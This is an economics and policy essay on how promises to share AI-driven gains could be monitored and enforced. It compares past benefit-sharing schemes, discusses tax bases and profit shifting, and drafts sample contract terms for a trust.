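A company's home government can stop it from keeping a promise of access. The United States, for example, leads restrictions on exporting AI chip technology to China. Dennis and colleagues note that it has had to coordinate these restrictions with Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. A supplier in any of these places could promise a Chinese developer cheap computing and then fail to get permission to deliver the chips.

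A government could also restrict the models themselves. For example, it could stop companies from installing their best models on servers abroad but still let foreigners use them through websites and APIs. Foreign users could keep the open models they already had, but a foreign government could not run a newer model on its own servers. Companies could therefore withdraw foreigners' access to the best models.

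Security worries can limit access too. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that ordinary consumers may never get powerful general models that are easy to misuse. A developer might offer the public a version with strong safeguards on biology and make laboratories apply for a less restricted one. Such a limit would be reasonable, because a model that helps a laboratory study a virus might also help someone use the virus to do harm. But a hospital in a poor country could have a good reason to want the less restricted version and little chance of proving that it can keep the model secure.

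Sharing money avoids most of these restrictions. A government that worries about another country's AI programme could still let a company pay for clinics there.

### Access in return for safety commitments

Governments could also use access as an incentive. Dennis and colleagues suggest that states with leading AI companies could offer benefits to countries that follow international safety rules. Adan and colleagues also make safety a condition of sharing. Their framework combines measures to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading with technology transfer, training and redistribution of economic gains.

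*Sharing the AI Windfall* gives a more concrete example, in which the United States would offer allies monitored access to private frontier models if they took steps at home to stop weaponised AI from spreading. Access through an API suits this kind of bargain because the United States could cut off an ally that broke its commitment. Open weights would not work because countries that hadn't signed could download them too.

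The same feature makes the offer hard to trust. A country that shut down its own AI programme might need years to rebuild it, while the United States could end API access in a day. The essay therefore suggests small, reversible steps, such as pausing a programme without dismantling it. Each side could also put money in escrow, which it would lose if it broke the agreement. These measures would help with modest bargains. For larger ones, the essay concedes that a country with an overwhelming lead in AI might be able to break almost any promise with little consequence. Such a country would be in a similar position to the trillion-dollar firm in the first section's example, but it would also have an army.

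The essay distinguishes benefit sharing from power sharing, which changes how strong the recipient is relative to the giver. Power sharing would include unmonitored access to the best models or a veto over how the United States uses them. A rival such as China would probably want some power sharing before it gave up developing advanced AI, because ordinary benefits would leave it dependent on American goodwill. But the United States would lose more of its lead the more power it shared.

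Critics raise three main objections to these bargains:

- **Coercion.** Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use access to push weaker ones into policies against their interests. Suppose a country runs its clinics on a foreign model, and switching to another would cost $300 million. The foreign government could demand concessions worth almost that much, on matters unrelated to AI safety.
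- **Dependence.** Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, argue that sharing has become a form of soft power in the contest between the United States and China. They think it may strengthen both countries' dominance instead of helping others to develop AI of their own.
- **Added risk.** More users mean more opportunities for misuse and for thieves to steal a model. *Sharing the AI Windfall* recalls the American programme Atoms for Peace, which shared the benefits of nuclear energy and may have contributed to the spread of nuclear weapons. It also warns that a country might speed up its AI programme in order to be paid for slowing down.

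Coercion is a serious danger, but less so when a country has a good alternative. If the clinics could switch to an open model for $20 million, the foreign government could demand far less. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that India might use its huge market to negotiate for both advanced models and the means to develop its own. Few poor countries could bargain like that alone, so Wiaterek and Snoeij also recommend looking at regional alliances.

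The risk of misuse depends on what a government shares. A tool that only reads chest X-rays is much safer to share than a general model. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with digital infrastructure and applications for development. But these are less useful as inducements, because a state with an advanced AI programme probably wants the general model.

Another problem is that exchanging access for safety rewards countries that can offer something, such as chip factories, a rival AI programme or help with export controls. Taiwan has a lot to offer, while Malawi has very little. Such an exchange may be good policy, but it would be a poor way to reach the people who need help most.

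### If markets spread AI anyway

Access to AI may spread without anyone having to promise it, which is the best argument for relying on it. The World Bank says that steam engines took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity took 40 and the internet took 20. Middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. Companies want more customers, and competition has pushed down the price of running a model of a given quality. If a family would pay $50 a year for an AI tutor that costs $5, it gains $45 without any treaty or lawsuit.

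Selling access to AI also avoids the commitment problem, because a firm that makes money from each customer has a reason to keep selling. If it instead had to give away a tenth of its profit, its incentive to stop would grow as profits rose. For people who already have phones, electricity and some education, selling AI cheaply will probably do more good over the next few years than any of the sharing promises made so far.

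The argument is weaker for the poorest people, who are the least profitable customers. Only one of the world's 25 low-income countries, Rwanda, had published a national AI strategy by mid-2026. The World Bank expects AI to raise productivity much less in developing countries than in rich ones at current levels of use. Prices could also stop falling if rising development costs leave only a few companies at the frontier.

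Cheap access also doesn't replace wages lost to automation, which is already putting pressure on countries that rely on call centres and back-office work. A company that promises only to keep selling its product cheaply is promising little more than it would do anyway. Paying for electricity, teachers or cash transfers would cost the company more and would help people whom the market is unlikely to serve.

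Nobody yet knows how much a chatbot helps people in extreme poverty beyond what cash alone does. *What 21,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about AI utility in extreme poverty contexts* describes early pilots that measured only whether people used chatbots and whether they found them easy to use. The team that ran the pilots plans to compare people who receive cash with people who receive cash and a chatbot, using economic measures that it thinks predict long-term income.

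## Monitoring and enforcement compared across the cases

Free chatbots, vaccine contracts and seed royalties are very different things to promise, but the promises can go wrong at the same few points. The main cases compare as follows:

| Promise, and who makes it | Trigger | Contribution base | Monitor | Who can bring a case | Cost of breach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagoya-style contracts: users of plants and samples | Access, then milestones or sales | Fees, or a percentage of profit or royalties | Checkpoints, active in 33 countries | The provider | Damages, and fines in a few countries | About $54 million for 22 governments |
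| Plant Treaty: seed breeders | Sale of a variety that other breeders can't use | 0.77% of sales | The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) | The seed bank or the FAO | Arbitration | First sizeable payment after 14 years |
| Cali Fund: nobody, since payment is voluntary | Use of genetic data by a large company | 1% of profit or 0.1% of revenue | None | Nobody | None | $7,085 in about 20 months |
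| High Seas Treaty: richer member states | Membership | Half of a state's budget share | The treaty's members | Other members | Mainly diplomatic | No payments when it took effect |
| COVAX: governments and vaccine makers | Vaccine supply | Doses for 20% of each population | Gavi and the WHO | COVAX's partners, under purchase contracts | Little | Less than half the doses forecast for 2021 |
| EU vaccine contract: AstraZeneca | Quarterly dates | 300 million doses | The European Commission | The Commission | €10 per late dose, by court order | Delivery about nine months late |
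| Patent pledge: Moderna | The Covid pandemic | Use of its patents | None | Nobody, except as a defence when sued | None | 17 months of protection |
| Flu framework: vaccine makers | Use of the WHO's laboratories; a flu pandemic | Half the laboratories' costs; about a tenth of output | The WHO | The WHO | Arbitration | $350 million paid; doses never yet due |
| Pandemic Agreement: participating manufacturers | A pandemic emergency | 20% of production | The WHO | Undecided | Undecided | Not in force |
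| Windfall Clause: AI developers | Profit above 0.1% of world output | The whole group's profit | The distributor | The distributor | Usually just the unpaid debt | No known signatory |
| Profit cap: OpenAI | Investors reach their caps | Profit above the caps | OpenAI's nonprofit | Two attorneys general | A possible court order | Swapped for shares before any payment |
| Founders' pledge: Anthropic's founders | No date | 80% of their wealth | The press | Nobody | Reputation | Largely untested |
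| Yearly dividend: Alaska | Each year | About half the fund's average earnings | Public accounts | Residents, who lost | None | Paid every year, but below the formula since 2016 |
| Sanders's bill: AI companies, by compulsion | AI sales above $200 million | Half the company's shares | Tax officials | The government | A penalty calculated at 60% | Not law |
| Free access: AI companies | None | Whatever the company offers | None | Nobody | Lost customers | Wide use, uneven gains |

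Most of the failures happened before anyone could have gone to court. Seed companies rarely triggered the Plant Treaty's payment requirement, and the licensed hoodia product never reached the market, so there were no royalties to share. No one is obliged to pay into the Cali Fund. Users of genetic resources sometimes owe money under Nagoya-style contracts, but few provider countries could tell if they didn't pay.

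Lawsuits helped the claimants less than they had hoped. The European Commission got its order against AstraZeneca months after it most needed the doses. Pfizer and the Alaskans who sued their governor lost most or all of their cases because the promisor in each case had kept a right to change its mind. OpenAI's nonprofit never sued, since most of its directors also ran the company that would have owed it the money.

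The flu companies' yearly payments have the best record. The companies have a reason to pay because they need the WHO's laboratories every season, and they have little to argue about because the total they owe comes from a known budget. But $25 million a year is a small sum for the drug industry. No private firm in the table has given away a large share of an enormous gain after receiving it. The pandemic flu doses, the Windfall Clause and the OpenAI Foundation's warrant might all work, but nobody has had to honour them yet.

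### What a monitor would have to measure

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) compares possible taxes on AI and points out that officials must be able to verify a tax base from records. Whoever enforces a promise to share AI gains must likewise be able to verify from records what is owed. An AI company could owe a share of its profit, revenue, equity, computing power or model use, and each leaves different records.

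**Profit.** Accountants already work out a company's profit, and tax authorities can check it against years of earlier filings. A promise that covers only profit from AI is harder to monitor. A search company that uses a model to choose advertisements could attribute almost any share of its profit to the model, so it would report a small one. Faivre and Cen mention one remedy, making companies put their AI work in a separate subsidiary. As with the split in Sanders's bill, someone would still have to check the prices that parts of the group charge each other.

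Economists like charges on unusually high profits because a company would have done the work for less. But Korinek and Lockwood (2026) warn that a true windfall is hard to distinguish from the reward for an earlier risk. Suppose ten companies each spend $100 billion on a project with a one-in-ten chance of returning $1 trillion. The winner seems to have made a $900 billion windfall, but on average the ten companies only break even. A heavy charge on the winner would discourage all of them from trying.

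**Revenue.** Sales are harder to hide than profit because every customer has a copy of the invoice. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) discusses one critic's suggestion of a levy of about 3 percent on revenue from AI models. A company with $50 billion of such revenue would owe $1.5 billion, even in a year when it made a loss. It could reduce the levy by bundling a model with other software and attributing more of the price to that software.

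Faivre and Cen have a clever answer to this sort of relabelling. They count a product as AI if the company markets it as AI. The company could escape by keeping quiet about its models, but it would probably lose customers and investors.

**Equity.** Equity is the easiest base to count because a company already keeps a register of its shares. It is harder to value when the company is private, because the price is set every few months with a few investors rather than daily on a stock market. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in its March funding round. A duty to hand over a fixed percentage of the shares avoids the valuation problem, but issuing new shares can still dilute that stake.

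**Computing power.** Training a model takes a measurable number of arithmetic operations on chips that only a few companies make. Lawmakers already use this number to decide which models need closer oversight. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists thresholds of 10²⁵ operations in the EU's AI Act and 10²⁶ in an order by President Biden that his successor revoked. Cloud companies record how much computing each customer uses, and utilities meter the electricity.

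But computing power is a cost, and it doesn't track the gain very well. If engineers halve the computing needed to write a piece of software, the company owes half as much for something worth the same as before. A company could also avoid the duty by training its models abroad or, if the duty applied only to rented computing, by building its own data centre. Fixed thresholds go out of date too, and Scholefield and colleagues cite researchers who would revise them as often as every couple of months.

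**Units of use.** Companies bill for many AI services by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes that governments collect a percentage surcharge on tokens at the point of sale. The cloud company that runs the model would count and report the tokens, so the government wouldn't have to rely on the developer's figures.

Irwin and colleagues describe several ways a developer could cheat. The same sentence can be split into tokens in several valid ways, so the developer could report the lowest count. It could also secretly answer with a cheaper model, or leave out the reasoning tokens that customers never see. An auditor could fall back on charging the average for each type of model, but Irwin and colleagues say that neither outside counting nor reliable averages exist yet. For now, auditors would need access to the developer's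 internal systems. When the developer also owns the cloud company, as Google does, the cloud company can't serve as an independent counter.

A token surcharge raises money where people use AI, which helps countries with no AI companies to tax. It helps the poorest countries less. If people in Malawi spent $5 million a year on AI, a 10 percent surcharge would raise $500,000, and Malawians would probably pay much of it through higher prices.

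### How profit moves

Irwin and colleagues note that technology companies have long cut their taxes by transferring patents and software to subsidiaries in low-tax countries. An AI company could do the same with the rights to a model, which would also reduce its profit-sharing payment.

Suppose a company makes a profit of $60 billion at home, where the tax rate is 21 percent. It has also promised to share 10 percent of its domestic profit. It then moves its model to a subsidiary in a country with a 5 percent tax rate and pays the subsidiary $55 billion a year to use it:

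| | No shifting | Shifting | Shifting with a 15% minimum tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit at home | $60 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Profit in the subsidiary | $0 | $55 billion | $55 billion |
| Total tax | $12.6 billion | $3.8 billion | $9.3 billion |
| Sharing payment | $6 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |

The 15 percent figure comes from the global minimum tax that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, brokered in 2021. The tax applies to groups with at least €750 million in yearly revenue. If a subsidiary pays less than 15 percent, its host country can collect the difference, and if the host doesn't, other countries where the group operates may be able to. In the example, which ignores some exemptions, shifting profits saves $3.3 billion in tax under the minimum tax, compared with $8.8 billion without it.

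The minimum tax weakens the motive for moving the model, but the sharing payment still falls by $5.5 billion. The government that collects the top-up tax it imposes has no duty to share the money. The minimum tax is weaker still for American developers. In January 2026 the participating governments agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from the rules that let other countries collect the top-up when the host country does not. A host country can still collect its own top-up from these groups.

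A sharing contract can avoid the problem by counting the profit of the whole group. The $55 billion fee is then a cost to one company and income to another, so it cancels out, and the payment stays at $6 billion. A foreign government that wanted its own share could tax the group's profit in proportion to local sales, as many American states do with companies that operate across state lines. A country with 2 percent of the group's sales would count 2 percent of the group's profit, or $1.2 billion, as local. It would need the group's worldwide accounts, and the company's home government might well object.

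### Gains that never reach a customer

A company may do better by keeping a model to itself than by selling access to it. Suppose it sells access for $20 billion a year and owes 5 percent of those sales, or $1 billion. If it then withdraws the model from sale and uses it to design drugs that bring in $50 billion a year, it takes in more money and owes nothing on model sales. Faivre and Cen warn that a levy on paid access could encourage this kind of in-house development.

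A duty on the whole group's revenue or profit would cover the drug sales. It would miss the gain if the company used the model mainly to build better models, because there might be no extra sales or profit for years. The company's shares would probably still rise in value if it honestly told investors what it had, so equity is the best base for capturing internal gains, provided that disclosure happens.

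Korinek and Lockwood analyse an extreme version of this, in which AI companies reinvest nearly everything and people consume little of what AI produces. Taxes on sales to consumers then raise very little, so the government has to take some of the capital, but taking too much would leave less to grow. In their simplest model, if people value a benefit next year at 96 percent of the same benefit now, the best rate is 4 percent of the capital each year. In a variant where capital returns 20 percent a year and people are keener to consume some of the growth early, the best rate is about 11 percent.

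A monitor could use electricity consumption to roughly check a company's internal use. If a data centre draws 1,000 megawatts and the company's paying customers account for about 400, the monitor can ask what the other 600 are for. The company may have a good answer, such as training its next model. If a developer rents its computing, the cloud company could supply similar figures. If the developer owns its data centres, outsiders may see little more than the electricity bill.

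### What auditors can see, and the White House Accord

Outsiders already check some of these records, but each sees a different part. A financial auditor sees revenue and costs without knowing what a model did inside the company. A cloud company sees how busy the chips were, but not what the work was worth. Tax officials can demand more, though they have little reason to measure a gain that isn't yet taxable.

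President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. The signatories have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. By 31 January, they also aim to have minimum internal standards in place and to hold a meeting of an independent board committee (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). No date has been set for the auditors to finish their work.

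The Accord covers only safety, and none of its four layers of controls deals with profit or who receives it. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes most of the text. The auditors are to assess whether a company's controls on its models are "operating as intended" in areas such as cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into other systems.

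The safety promises are also weak by the table's standards. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. Her firm sells AI audits, so she has an interest in the answer, but it is a good question when each company chooses its own auditor.

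The Accord could still make gains a little easier to monitor. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and one could be a common record of how much computing each company uses internally. But an expert on whether models can hack a power grid is unlikely to know whether a $55 billion licence fee is fair, so a sharing promise would need its own auditor, whom the recipients should choose.

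### What governments could withhold

Good records achieve little unless someone can withhold something the company needs. Governments control several such things for AI companies.

Any government can set conditions for selling AI in its market. The EU already does this for safety, and its AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover for providers of general-purpose models. The EU could similarly require developers to show a contract to share their gains, as some campaigners propose for vaccines. A company that cares only about profit would agree to share 10 percent of its worldwide profit to stay in a market that supplies 20 percent of that profit, but it would leave a market that supplies 5 percent. Malawi couldn't extract anything alone, but a group of countries could if its members were willing to go without the company's models for a while.

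Public contracts are easier to use because a government can choose another supplier. For American developers, contracts with the US government matter most. In 1965 President Johnson required federal contractors to offer equal employment opportunity, and the rule lasted until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A sharing condition could also last for decades, or the next president could revoke it. It would also weaken as the company grew, since no company would pay $100 billion a year to keep contracts that earn it $2 billion.

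Enforcement through chips and data centres is better timed, because a company needs them before it makes large profits. The United States licenses exports of advanced chips, while Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control other parts of the supply chain. But a state that can demand a share of the gains may keep it for itself. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales in China in return for export licences.

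Local governments and utilities decide whether a data centre gets land and electricity. Faivre and Cen describe a rule in Ohio under which large data centres must pay for at least 85 percent of the electricity capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. The company takes on this obligation when it needs the connection, before it knows how well its business will do. A regulator could make sharing gains a condition of connection in the same way, though a company that disliked the terms could build in another state.

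Stock exchange rules look weaker because American exchanges and their regulator can make a company describe its sharing promises but have limited power to make it share. In December 2024, a federal appeals court threw out Nasdaq's rules on the diversity of company boards, holding that the regulator had no authority to approve them. A company can also put off listing. Basu reports that OpenAI delayed its listing until it could "make confident safety decisions" and was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors instead.

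Tax is the strongest of these powers. Tax offices can inspect accounts and seize assets, and they already employ auditors. The US Senate can pass tax laws with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes most bills need, but a later Congress can repeal them just as easily. Faivre and Cen also warn that AI companies are rich and organised while the people who would benefit are scattered, so lobbying may leave a tax full of exemptions.

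### When the home country won't act for foreigners

The United States holds most of these powers over the leading American developers. People in other countries have no vote there and can't force it to enforce a promise made to them. It may also resist when other countries try to enforce one themselves. Irwin and colleagues note that it threatened tariffs against countries that taxed American companies' digital services. They suggest that countries act together, since the EU was large enough to pass its AI Act despite American opposition.

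Private arbitration is another way to enforce a promise when a government is unwilling to help. More than 170 countries have joined the New York Convention of 1958, under which their courts enforce arbitration awards from other member countries, with limited exceptions. If a trust won an award against an AI company, it could ask courts in Ireland or Japan, without any American official's help, to seize the company's local bank deposits or money that local customers owed the company.

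This method can recover only what the company keeps abroad. If the company owed $100 billion and had $40 billion of assets in countries willing to enforce the award, the other $60 billion could not be collected. The United States could also forbid the company to pay. A trust outside the country that already held some of the company's shares would have less to collect, though a hostile government could still try to freeze those shares.

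### A sample set of terms

A contract could combine the more successful parts of the earlier cases. The numbers below are only illustrations:

| Term | Draft | Problem it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | The top company and every company it controls make the promise to a trust for people in all countries. | OpenAI's charter names no one who can claim. |
| Trigger | The group's yearly profit passes $200 billion or its market value passes $5 trillion. Both figures rise with the world economy. | Breeders could use the Plant Treaty's seeds without ever owing anything. |
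| Base | 10% of profit above $200 billion or 0.5% of market value above $5 trillion, whichever is more. The company may pay in shares. | Reinvestment and internal use can hide profit. |
| Advance transfer | The trust gets 5% of the shares at signing, and more whenever the company issues new ones. Dividends count towards the duty. | Payment after the gain is the hardest to collect. |
| Independent trustee | Outside bodies choose trustees with no stake in the company. The trustees choose the auditor and need a court's approval to settle a claim for less than its value. | OpenAI and its nonprofit shared most of their directors. |
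| Standing | The trustees can start arbitration. If they do nothing for six months, any participating government or listed charity can. | The public can't sue OpenAI for neglecting it. |
| Penalty | An unpaid debt becomes a claim to shares worth 2.5 times as much. | Ordinary damages let a company gamble on winning in court. |
| Amendment | The trustees and the company can update how they measure the gain. Nobody can lower the percentages after the trigger. | OpenAI dropped its profit cap before investors reached it. |
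| Successors | A buyer of the models must sign first. The trust registers a claim over the models, and the profits of companies that split off count together for 20 years. | A company could sell or divide its way out. |

Suppose a company worth $10 trillion reports a profit of only $300 billion because it has spent $700 billion on its next models. It would owe $10 billion based on profit but $25 billion based on market value, so it would pay the larger amount. If it is short of cash, it can issue new shares to the trust. Google and other companies with large businesses besides AI would probably want a higher threshold.

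Suppose the profit is $1 trillion and the company owes $80 billion. If it refuses to pay, it risks losing shares worth $200 billion. With a 40 percent chance of enforcement, its expected loss is also $80 billion, and legal costs and bad publicity make paying the better choice. A court might still refuse to enforce the penalty. The contract could instead set the duty at 25 percent and reduce it to 10 percent for payment on time, but a judge might treat that as a penalty too. A statute would be safer.

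Registering a claim over the models would help if the company sold them to a buyer who didn't know about the promise. Lenders register claims over a borrower's property for the same reason, and such claims usually survive a sale. Registration would not help much if the engineers left and built a similar model elsewhere. Companies may also want protection against paying twice, through taxes and sharing payments. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a clause could excuse a company if the two together passed a reasonable limit.

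### Would early terms lock in a bad design?

Nobody knows what the AI industry will look like when the trigger is met, so a contract signed now could easily measure the wrong thing. The Plant Treaty's members have struggled for years to fix their payment rules. A promise that used a threshold of 10²⁵ operations could go out of date much sooner.

Bova and colleagues provide some support for waiting to sign. In their model of an AI race, the range of clauses that every firm would accept is often wider after they learn who is ahead. If that were true in practice, companies could sign later with better information. But the model assumes that the winner will pay, and OpenAI became less generous as the money got closer.

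The sample terms deal with the objection by letting the company and the trustees change how they count profit but not reduce the share. The High Seas Treaty has a similar rule, under which members keep making the original payments until they agree on better ones. The percentage could still be wrong. Ten percent could be far too low if AI replaces most human work, in which case governments would have to tax the rest.

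The power to amend is also dangerous, since a company could describe a cut as a technical correction. For example, changing how internal research is valued might halve the base while leaving the 10 percent unchanged. The trustees should therefore publish an estimate of how much each amendment would cost the trust, and a court should be able to block the amendment.

### Would companies that sign fall behind?

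A company that signs alone becomes less attractive to investors. Suppose it would otherwise be worth $500 billion and wants to raise $50 billion. Without a promise, it would have to sell about 9.1 percent of itself. If it had promised away a tenth of all its future profits, it would be worth $450 billion and would have to sell 10 percent, which is a real but fairly small cost. If it had promised away half, it would have to sell almost 17 percent, and a rival that had promised nothing could raise money much more cheaply.

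The yearly duty in the sample terms should cost the company less than a tenth of its value, because nothing is due on the first $200 billion of profit. Transferring the 5 percent of shares has an immediate cost, so a company worried about rivals could do it in steps, for instance 1 percent after each of its next five funding rounds.

The all-or-nothing clause that Bova and colleagues assume means no company has to commit first, but it also lets a single holdout block the agreement. A company may prefer to hold out, because staying out of a partial deal would let it benefit from a safer race without giving anything up. A Chinese developer might refuse for political reasons alone. The contract could instead take effect once companies with, say, 80 percent of the industry's revenue had signed. No single company could then veto it, but the signatories would again be competing with companies that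 owe nothing under it.

Large markets could close this gap by charging every seller, whether or not it has signed. If the EU collected a levy on AI sales in Europe and let companies deduct what they paid to the trust, a company would gain little there by refusing to sign. The levy would not cover models that companies use only internally, and European governments would be tempted to keep the money.
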